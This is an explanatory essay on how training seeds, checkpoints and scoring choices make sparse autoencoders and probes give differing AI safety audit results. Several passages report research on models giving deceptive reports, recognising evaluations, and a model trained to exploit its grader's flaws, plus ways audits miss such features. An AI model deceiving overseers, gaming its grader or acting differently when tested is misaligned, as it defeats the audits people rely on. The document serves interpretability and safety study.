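# How the choice of training checkpoint and random seed in interpretability tools affects AI safety conclusions

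## What is chosen when an interpretability tool is trained

Interpretability research aims to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Developers of large language models use it in safety work. Before a release, they may want to know whether a model misleads its users, or behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. To build most interpretability tools, a researcher records numbers from inside the model under study (the target model) and trains a second system to interpret them.

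To train an interpretability tool, a researcher chooses which saved version of the target model to record from, which seed to use (the number that fixes the random parts of a training run), and when to stop training. Another researcher could reasonably choose differently and end up with a somewhat different tool. Whether the two would reach the same conclusions about the target model's safety is an empirical question.

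### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, uses activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each of these activations contains 2,304 numbers.

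Safety researchers want to read these vectors because they can carry information that never reaches the model's written answer. But the numbers have no labels, and single neurons respond to unrelated contexts, which researchers call polysemanticity. A high value in entry 1,507 therefore can't be assumed to mean that the text concerns medicine. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a hypothesised cause called superposition, in which the model encodes more features than the layer has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. If this hypothesis is right, an activation is a mixture of features, and researchers have no list of what those features are.

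Researchers usually try to recover the list by training a tool, though a few methods need no training. The logit lens, for instance, multiplies an activation by the target model's own output matrix to see which words it makes most likely, but it can express a finding only as words from the model's vocabulary. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its trained classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison is limited because a manufacturer can check a thermometer against melting ice, but an auditor has no such reference for most of what they would like to measure in a language model, since nobody can observe directly what the model represents.

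### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that takes an activation apart into a few vectors from a large learned set and then puts it together again. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as follows, for an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and an SAE with $n$ latents:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

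$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder, in the upper line, subtracts a learned offset from the activation and computes $n$ scores, one per latent. The ReLU function then replaces every negative score with zero. Usually $n$ is far larger than $d$, but only a few scores stay above zero for any one token. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, on OpenAI's GPT-4, has 16 million latents. The decoder, in the lower line, multiplies each latent's vector of $d$ numbers, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by that latent's score and adds up the results. Together the columns form the SAE's dictionary.

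Suppose only latents 402 and 7,715 are active for some token, with scores of 3.1 and 1.2. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is then 3.1 times vector 402, plus 1.2 times vector 7,715, plus the offset. To find out what latent 402 represents, a researcher collects passages where its score is high. If they are all citations of court cases, she labels the latent accordingly, and people start to call it a court-citation feature. This labeling happens after training and doesn't affect it.

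What training does is adjust the matrices and offsets so as to make this loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term is the sum of the scores multiplied by $\lambda$, which the researcher sets; it penalizes activity and so pushes most scores to zero. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. It also shrinks the scores that ought to stay large. Partly for that reason, Gao and colleagues prefer the TopK variant, which keeps the $k$ highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and needs only the squared error as its loss. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) interprets TopK as choosing $k$ vectors out of $n$ and rebuilding the input from their weighted sum.

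Neither loss measures whether a latent is meaningful. Researchers have no labels for a language model's internal features, as *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out, so they optimise reconstruction and sparsity as stand-ins. An infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent for each and still offer no insight into the model. The loss also has many local optima, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that changing only the seed produces a partly different dictionary.

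The usual score for reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a body of text. A tool that always guesses the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Gao and colleagues report only the fraction on the right, so their normalised error of 0.2 is an FVE of 0.8. Because FVE is an average, a tool could lose a concept that matters in one token out of a hundred thousand with hardly any effect on the score, and the concepts of interest in safety work are often rare.

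FVE also applies to the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models in which one turns an activation into text and the other turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the NLA in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

### The linear probe

An SAE learns without labels. A probe needs them: it is a simple classifier that reads one property, chosen in advance, from activations. In a linear probe the classifier consists of a direction $w$, with as many entries as the activation, and an offset $b$. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the common version that averages over the $T$ tokens of a text:

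$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} w \cdot x_j + b$$

The more the activations point along $w$, the higher the score $s$. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that best separate labelled examples, such as requests for help with a cyberattack and harmless requests. A threshold, which also has to be chosen, then turns the score into a verdict. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind set theirs on separate validation data by minimising a weighted sum of errors. They gave a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a legitimate security question. Those weights depend on a judgement about which mistakes users of a commercial product will tolerate. An auditor looking for rare misconduct might choose very different weights, which would give a different threshold for the same probe.

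### Two training runs

Every reading of this sort depends on two training runs. In the first, a developer trains the target model, typically on a large amount of text and then with examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, and saves its weights at intervals. In the second, a researcher freezes one of these saved versions, records its activations, and trains the tool on them. The tool's weights also change during training, and the researcher may save them at intervals.

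People use the word "checkpoint" for saved versions from either training run, the model's or the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model, that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They also describe later checkpoints at which the NLA's prose had become worse. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports results for "checkpoint 12,207", meaning an SAE after just under 50 million tokens of its own training. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the word more loosely. Its phrase "manually select checkpoints" refers to choosing among separate tools in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, that differ in how many latents are active on average.

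The target snapshot is the saved version of the target model that supplied the tool's training activations, and a tool checkpoint is a version of the tool saved during its own training. If a developer saves a model in March, trains an SAE on that snapshot in April, and continues training the model until its release in June, then an audit of the June model with the April SAE uses a target snapshot that is three months out of date, whichever tool checkpoint the researcher chooses. Such gaps are ordinary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that they typically start their NLAs for frontier models from versions saved before reinforcement learning or early in it. A model's public name does not identify the exact snapshot, which is presumably why the code released with *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) pins the exact revision of every model and SAE.

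The seed used to train the tool fixes its starting weights and, in many set-ups, the order of the training data. The two can be varied separately. Paulo and Belrose varied the starting weights and kept the data order the same, while *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* includes six runs with different starting weights for each configuration and a further pair to test data order.

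The seed should matter less for a linear probe because, as Alain and Bengio note, fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local optimum. Non-linear probes have no such guarantee. Kramár and colleagues trained every probe in their main comparison from 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. This reduced test loss by 0.008 on average compared with the median seed, which is small relative to the 0.039 difference between the plain linear probe and their best design. But the seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they selected, so the selection rule also affects the results.

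Stopping rules vary. Gao and colleagues compare training until the available compute has been put to best use with training until the loss converges. The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the dictionary's width, so a dictionary ten times as wide needs four to four and a half times the data. They say that in practice one would ideally stop somewhere between the two points. Others watch the loss curve. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports that the loss of its transcoders, close relatives of SAEs, levelled off after about 4,000 steps. Individual latents may still be changing at that point, because a level curve shows only that average reconstruction has stopped improving.

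Karvonen and colleagues tested this more directly by scoring saved SAEs at six points between 0 and 500 million training tokens. Many of their measures had made most of their improvement by 50 million tokens, but they caution that a small numerical gain after that can hide a large qualitative improvement, especially in larger dictionaries. For NLAs, FVE keeps rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, without a plateau, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the training budget for each model pragmatically.

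Researchers also choose the layer and the training data, and these choices can affect the results more than the others. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to detect deceptive answers. Accuracy was close to chance in early layers, peaked in the middle layers and declined slightly after that. A researcher who had tried only an early layer would have concluded that deception can't be detected from the model's activations.

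### Four kinds of safety claim

How much any of this matters depends on what an audit asserts. Take an imaginary model and four imaginary findings about it.

"The model represents whether the user is a child" is a claim that a concept is present in the model. Another dictionary might spread that concept over several latents, none of which would be labelled that way, and the finding would be missing from the audit even though the model had not changed. Conversely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the half of an NLA that writes the text could infer more than the activation contains, though they think this risk is smaller for SAEs and probes. Researchers can at least check a claim of presence against the model's behaviour by altering the activation along the supposed direction and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

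A different tool could overturn the claim that "none of the 65,000 latents concerns hiding mistakes from users" by containing the missing latent. In a similar case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. They fitted an SAE and an NLA at the same layer, both on generic text. Audits with the SAE found features for single quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting the grader. The NLA's output explicitly mentioned that idea. However, the NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the grader's flaws.

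A claim about a rate might read: "The model recognised that it was being tested in 12% of transcripts." Such recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. A different tool, or the same tool with another threshold, would count different transcripts. In *AgentDecept*, for example, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) replayed transcripts of AI agents at work through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations to detect reports contradicted by the record of the agent's actions. Of 37 transcripts with such false reports, the probe caught 7 when they set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1% per neutral turn, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. The rule for combining tokens also affects the count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a transcript evaluation-aware if the NLA's text for any of 50 sampled tokens suggests it, a rule they describe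 as arbitrary. If each token independently had a 1% chance of a false flag, the rule would mark 39% of transcripts by accident. The rule marked only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, so the real figure is evidently far lower, but it would change with the number of tokens sampled.

Lastly, a claim of change, such as "reinforcement learning raised evaluation awareness from 5% to 15%", compares two snapshots of the target model. If the auditor uses one tool on both, the tool may fit the snapshot it was trained on better than the other, and that difference in fit may account for part of the ten-point rise. If she trains a new tool for each snapshot, the two tools can differ because of their seeds and stopping points, even where the model has not changed.

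## Dictionaries trained on the same data from different seeds

Some researchers have hoped that an SAE could list every feature a model has, which would let an auditor check broad properties such as "a model will never lie". Paulo and Belrose point out that this assumes the model has a single correct decomposition and that SAEs can find it. If so, two SAEs trained on the same model snapshot and data, with the same settings, should learn the same dictionary even if their random starting weights differ.

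Early evidence seemed to support this. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the seed, based on two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite two studies of GPT-2 in which over 90% of latents had a counterpart. But *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported that its SAEs from different seeds did not find the same features, although their feature spaces were notably similar overall.

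### Matching latents

Shuffling an SAE's latents doesn't change what it computes, so there is no reason to expect latent 402 of one dictionary to correspond to latent 402 of another. Any comparison therefore has to start by pairing up latents across the two dictionaries. The usual measure of how well two latents match is cosine similarity, the dot product of their vectors after each is scaled to length 1. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between random directions in 768 dimensions, it rarely exceeds 0.1.

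Paulo and Belrose pair latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose dictionaries A and B have three latents each, and their decoder vectors have these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Of the six possible one-to-one matchings, A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3 has the highest total similarity, 2.06. Pairing A2 with B3 and A3 with B2 instead gives 2.04, and the other four matchings give 1.01 or less. The algorithm therefore pairs A3 with B3, which it hardly resembles, because the total is slightly higher when B2 is paired with A2 than with A3. If a pair needs a similarity of at least 0.7 to count as shared, two of the three latents are shared.

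A looser rule allows several latents in A to have the same partner in B. A3 then matches B2 at 0.81, and all three latents count as shared. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, and count a pair only if both runs produce it with a similarity above 0.7. If the encoder run produced the same pairs with similarities of 0.90, 0.64 and 0.20, only A1 would count as shared. Depending on the rule, these two dictionaries share 33%, 67% or 100% of their latents.

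Real dictionaries are less sensitive to the matching rule than this toy case. Paulo and Belrose's result hardly changed when they used each latent's nearest neighbour instead. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) allowed shared partners in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found that one-to-one matching gave almost the same matches. The threshold deserves more caution, because two vectors with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other preserves only about half of its squared length. But at least in the Pythia dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared, the similarities formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated pairs, so a threshold between them was a natural choice.

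### How much two dictionaries share

For their main comparison, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a layer) of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Two SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens from different starting weights shared 42% of their latents. They also trained SAEs on GPT-2, SmolLM and Llama 3.1 8B, each with roughly 36 latents per input dimension. For Llama, the largest of the four models, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%.

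The share of latents unique to one SAE fell slowly with more seeds. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. The decline fit a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls to zero, so some latents might remain unique however many SAEs one trains.

Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent and then use the explanation to predict which passages would activate it. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the predictions based on its explanation were right 86.5% of the time. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. An auditor who had only the second dictionary could easily have missed that the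 model distinguishes such abbreviations.

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with more latents or more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. Small dictionaries were also more reproducible in other work. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applied a similar matching test to a 15-latent SAE retrained from five seeds, and on average 93.3% of the latents matched. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the match rate across seeds fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, though the largest SAE also had twice as many latents active per token.

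A dictionary's width doesn't reliably predict how well its latents reproduce across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the proportion that almost never reappeared under another seed fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. An auditor therefore has to measure reproducibility for the specific model and layer.

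The overlap between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They suggest that TopK adds to the problem of local optima because it is discontinuous. When two latents have nearly equal scores for the last of the $k$ places, a tiny change in the weights can replace one with the other, and the replaced latent's score drops straight to zero. Under ReLU, a score falls to zero gradually. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

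Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rank the two types the other way round. They argue that researchers should treat consistency across seeds as a basic requirement for SAEs, and measure it by the average absolute cosine similarity of matched latents:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the vectors of the two dictionaries, and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M scored about 0.80, higher than standard ReLU SAEs. This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the proportion of latents above a threshold rather than an average similarity. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, and for each type of SAE they reported the settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries.

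However, the disagreement about TopK and ReLU is real. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), Paulo and Belrose suggested during peer review that differing numbers of dead latents, which never activate, could explain part of it. Song and colleagues' data fit that suggestion, since their standard SAEs had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered the average.

Like Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues find that ReLU SAEs are more reproducible than TopK SAEs. With just over 60 latents active per token, 0.3% of features in their ReLU SAE almost never reappeared, compared with 9.8% for TopK. But the ReLU SAE had a lower FVE, 0.833 against 0.892 for TopK. An auditor who switched to ReLU for reproducibility would therefore leave more of the variance in activations unexplained.

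### A shared starting point

Two dictionaries can also agree because their training started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that this was true of every SAE in Gemma Scope. Another group had used Gemma Scope to match features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think that group's positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

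SAEs with the same dimensions and the same seed can have identical weights before training. Each latent then starts as the same vector in both, and some of that similarity may remain after training. This complicates any study of feature agreement that relies on Gemma Scope. Such a study can show that those particular dictionaries agree, but not whether both SAEs learned a feature because the data required it or kept it from their shared initialization. Estimating how often a feature would reappear with a different seed would require training new SAEs.

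*Archetypal SAE* (2025) tries to make dictionaries for vision models more stable by requiring every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations, so that it lies within the convex hull of the data. Its dictionaries agreed better across runs than ordinary ones, but Brzozowski and Chung noticed the same problem here: each run began with the same set of cluster centres as its dictionary, so the distance between two dictionaries was zero before training.

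Two experiments tested the constraint and the starting point separately. In the first, ordinary TopK SAEs had the same initial dictionary but no constraint. On Pythia 160M, the average distance between their matched vectors (1 minus cosine similarity) was 0.112, compared with 0.170 for archetypal SAEs and 0.200 for TopK SAEs with random starts. In the second, archetypal SAEs had random starts. Over 50 million tokens, the distance between nearest neighbours in their two dictionaries fell from 0.88 to about 0.35, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to about 0.17.

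So the constraint slowed convergence here, and the dictionaries agreed because they had a common starting point. Brzozowski and Chung call convergence from different starting points "stabilization", and argue that only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features. They tested a single group of settings on one layer of one language model and one class of images, so the constraint may do better elsewhere.

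Runs can also share the same data order. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all kept it fixed. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and they acknowledge that this probably makes dictionaries easier to match. Two laboratories that trained SAEs independently would also shuffle the data differently, so their dictionaries would probably agree less than the published figures suggest.

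### The stability of one feature

An overlap of 42% describes a whole dictionary and leaves open whether a particular feature would return. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate this for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 active per token, and a billion tokens of web text. They then took one SAE as the reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each of its features:

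$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $e_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ in the reference SAE, $e_j^{(s)}$ is the $j$-th decoder vector of SAE number $s$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature with a match in 70 of the 95 SAEs has an estimated stability of 0.74, with a standard error of just under 0.05. With only one other SAE for comparison, the estimate could only be 0 or 1.

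The average estimate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimate is at least 0.95, which means a match in 91 or more of the 95 SAEs, and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means four matches or fewer. They found that 52.2% of features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it had levelled off at around 8% by 10 billion tokens.

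To measure what each group contributes, the researchers set some stable and unstable features to zero. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Even then, removing unstable features lowered FVE only slightly, while removing stable ones lowered it far more. They saw the same pattern when they replaced GPT-2's own activation with the altered reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted the next token. On average, then, the features that return under other seeds contribute more to both reconstruction and prediction.

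Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Automatically written explanations of unstable features tend to be about spelling, such as words that begin with "Div", whereas stable features more often have explanations like "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions". The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone.

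A good explanation isn't enough to show that a latent reflects something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, many latents still received explanations with high scores, but the proportion of stable features fell sharply. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* therefore recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check" in the ICML version of its abstract.

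Few auditors could train 96 SAEs, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict a feature's stability from statistics of a single SAE. They used three SAEs per setting to determine which features were stable. With six statistics, their classifier for Pythia 70M reached an AUROC of 0.869, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing would give 0.5. The best single predictor was crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.816. Crowded features were more likely to be stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated ones to be.

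The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models' own data. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 when the researchers rescaled the statistics for the new model, but 0.414, worse than guessing, when they did not. The share of stable latents fell as the number of active latents per token rose, from 64.2% with 64 to 55.7% with 128 and 3.4% with 256. Most latents in the SAE with 256 active latents were dead, but only about 16% of those that still fired were stable. An auditor who allows more active latents to improve reconstruction may therefore end up with hardly any features that another seed would reproduce.

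### Subspaces that return when features don't

When a feature has no match in a new dictionary, the new SAE may have missed that direction altogether, or it may describe the same region of activation space with different vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that it often does the latter. They use effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors occupies in practice. In groups of equal size, unstable features occupied roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (0.59 to 0.65), while stable features occupied about 620 (0.8). The principal directions of one SAE's unstable features also approximated the unstable features of other SAEs well.

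A synthetic example shows that SAEs trained from different seeds can learn similar subspaces without learning the same features. The researchers constructed 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. When they trained TopK SAEs on these activations from several seeds, the 80 generic features reappeared almost every time, but the 20 in the plane had a stability of only about 0.25. Any two non-parallel vectors in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, so an SAE has many ways to reconstruct that part of an activation about equally well, and the seed helps determine which it learns. The subspace spanned by the vectors learned for the plane was still much more similar across seeds than random subspaces would have been.

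The example shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features but, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that all unstable features in real models arise this way. The plane in the example also takes up only 2 of 32 dimensions, whereas the unstable features in GPT-2 occupy about 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture 60% of a vector's squared length on average, so agreement between two such regions is less striking than agreement between two planes.

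The subspace account also casts doubt on stable features, because in a crowded region another SAE might always contain some vector with a similarity of 0.7, even if that vector represented a different concept. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the latents fire. The activations of stable features and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Individual stable features therefore do seem to recur across seeds. The test doesn't cover unstable features, for which the subspace account may still be right.

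A latent can match a feature's direction almost perfectly and still not respond to that feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a toy model with known features and trained SAEs on it. In a good SAE, 2 of the 22 features with a close match were causally inert, meaning that the matching latent never fired when the feature was present, so removing the latent had no effect. In a badly degraded SAE, the number was 17. Some of these cases occurred because the toy model stored two features as exact opposites along one line. Bal's matching ignores the sign of the similarity, so a latent that fires for one of the pair also counts as a match for the other. Song and colleagues' PW-MCC also ignores the sign, but Gerasimov and colleagues require a positive similarity.

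### Methods that make dictionaries more reproducible

Because SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features, one remedy is to combine their dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the dictionaries of several SAEs and removed near-duplicates. They used the 16,384 features that reappeared most often to initialize the dictionary of a new SAE, then trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. An SAE initialized with the least reproducible features did worse than a randomly initialized one given the same short training.

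The pooled SAE scored slightly higher on two standard benchmark measures and slightly lower on two others, but a change of seed might produce differences of the same size. Some of its features became less stable during the final training, which suggests that less reproducible directions help with reconstruction.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) averages the outputs of several SAEs that differ only in their initial weights, without filtering out any latents. This matters to an auditor because pooling only the most reproducible features leaves out those found with only one or two seeds. The ensemble keeps them, but the resulting list is much longer and has many duplicates.

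Other methods change the SAE. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute the differences between seeds to the encoder, which computes all scores in one step. These scores are not the best ones for the current dictionary, and training then adjusts the dictionary to suit them. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a small optimisation problem solved for each activation. Across two vision and two language models, it improved agreement between seeds by 17.6% for dictionaries and 35.9% for scores, compared with the average of six SAE types.

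Choi and colleagues also used artificial data, where they knew the true features. As the number of true features rose from 3,072 to 12,288, the average similarity between a TopK dictionary and the true one fell from 0.98 to 0.18. ConSDL's similarity stayed close to perfect in all 16 settings. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary. This is good evidence that reproducibility is a sign of correctness, provided the runs really start from different points, as those of the archetypal SAEs did not.

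In a simpler proposal, *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung tie each latent's encoder vector to its decoder vector. This removes some of the freedom that lets runs diverge, and they report better agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) regularises the weights and uses Paulo and Belrose's matching criterion. Gerasimov and colleagues changed the loss to give more weight to errors in low-variance directions. This could reduce instability, but it made reconstruction substantially worse.

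### Rare features that matter for safety

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activations but shouldn't be taken for a complete list of the features a model uses. A claim about a single feature from a single dictionary is therefore weak, because another seed might not have produced that feature. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest, more reassuringly, that the features that matter to the model's functioning do reappear across seeds and that the rest are mostly fragments of spelling. Both views can be true of a typical dictionary, since the first concerns the number of features and the second their average contribution. But they have different implications for how an auditor should treat a feature that is both rare and important.

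Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features contribute little, but this is no reason to think that none of them matters for safety. Their masking experiment measures average effects on ordinary web text, where a rare but important latent would look negligible. For example, a latent that represents hiding a mistake from the user might fire on one token in 100,000. If removing it increased the model's prediction loss on those tokens by 3, a very large amount, the average loss over all tokens would go up by only 0.00003.

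In Song and colleagues' TopK SAE, latents that fired rarely were less stable across seeds than those that fired often. The rarest 127, with at most 2.4 activations per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.514 to their matches, compared with 0.964 for the 33 most frequent. Similarity varied widely among the rare latents (a standard deviation of 0.28), so some did reappear nearly unchanged. Experiments with artificial data suggest a reason. An SAE with fewer latents than there are true features gives a disproportionate share of its capacity to common features, and the rare ones compete for what is left.

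Lim and colleagues found that firing frequency alone predicted stability poorly, with an AUROC of 0.610. This seems to contradict the point above, but their result applies to moderately rare features and provides little evidence about very rare ones. They excluded every latent with fewer than 100 activations in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 per million, so their sample would not have included the latent in the example above, which would fire 10 times per million.

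Neither Paulo and Belrose nor Gerasimov and colleagues tested any safety-relevant features. Both used text from general web and pretraining corpora, and the features they describe concern words, phrases and citations. Song and colleagues leave the consistency of rare but potentially critical features to future work. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), which searches for the SAE latents involved in a model's refusals, cites the 30% overlap among its limitations and calls for replication with several SAEs.

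The cautious reading is safer for such a feature, but it doesn't weaken every claim equally. If a researcher has confirmed a latent for hiding mistakes by intervening on the model's activations, the result stands even if no other seed yields that latent, because the experiment was on the target model. Without such an experiment, the researcher has only a label, which isn't enough to confirm the latent because the SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also had convincing labels.

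A claim that a concept is absent has no such support. If a concept were as unstable as the features in the synthetic plane, with a stability of 0.25, three out of four new dictionaries would lack a close match for it. Filtering out unstable features could make this worse, since it would remove a rare genuine concept along with the spelling fragments. The SAE audits of the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 found no feature for exploiting the grader, but they may have missed one for this reason. One way to check would be to train SAEs on that model from many more seeds and count how many contain the feature.

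## Scores used to decide which dictionary to keep

Training SAEs for an audit usually produces many candidate dictionaries, from runs with different widths and seeds and from several tool checkpoints of each run. Two candidates may share fewer than half of their latents, so the choice between them affects which features the audit can report. To choose one, or to decide when to stop training, researchers need a score that is higher for dictionaries that describe the target model better and that stays about the same across repeated measurements.

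### Reconstruction, sparsity and dead latents

The scores that take the least compute come directly from training. Besides FVE, researchers track L0 (the average number of latents active per token) and the number of dead latents. *Mind the Tail* (2026) also counts a latent as dead if its firing rate is below a small threshold.

FVE treats all errors in an activation alike, although some affect the target model's predictions more than others. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also use loss recovered:

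$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary loss in predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace it. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the score is 0.98. Replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss so much that the score can be close to 1 even when the reconstruction raises the loss by 10%, as in this example.

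Reconstruction scores also depend on which tokens the researcher includes. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) found that a released Gemma Scope SAE had an FVE of 0.863 without the special token that opens each text and −3.5 with it. The activation at that token is very large and the SAE reconstructs it badly, so its error dominates the average.

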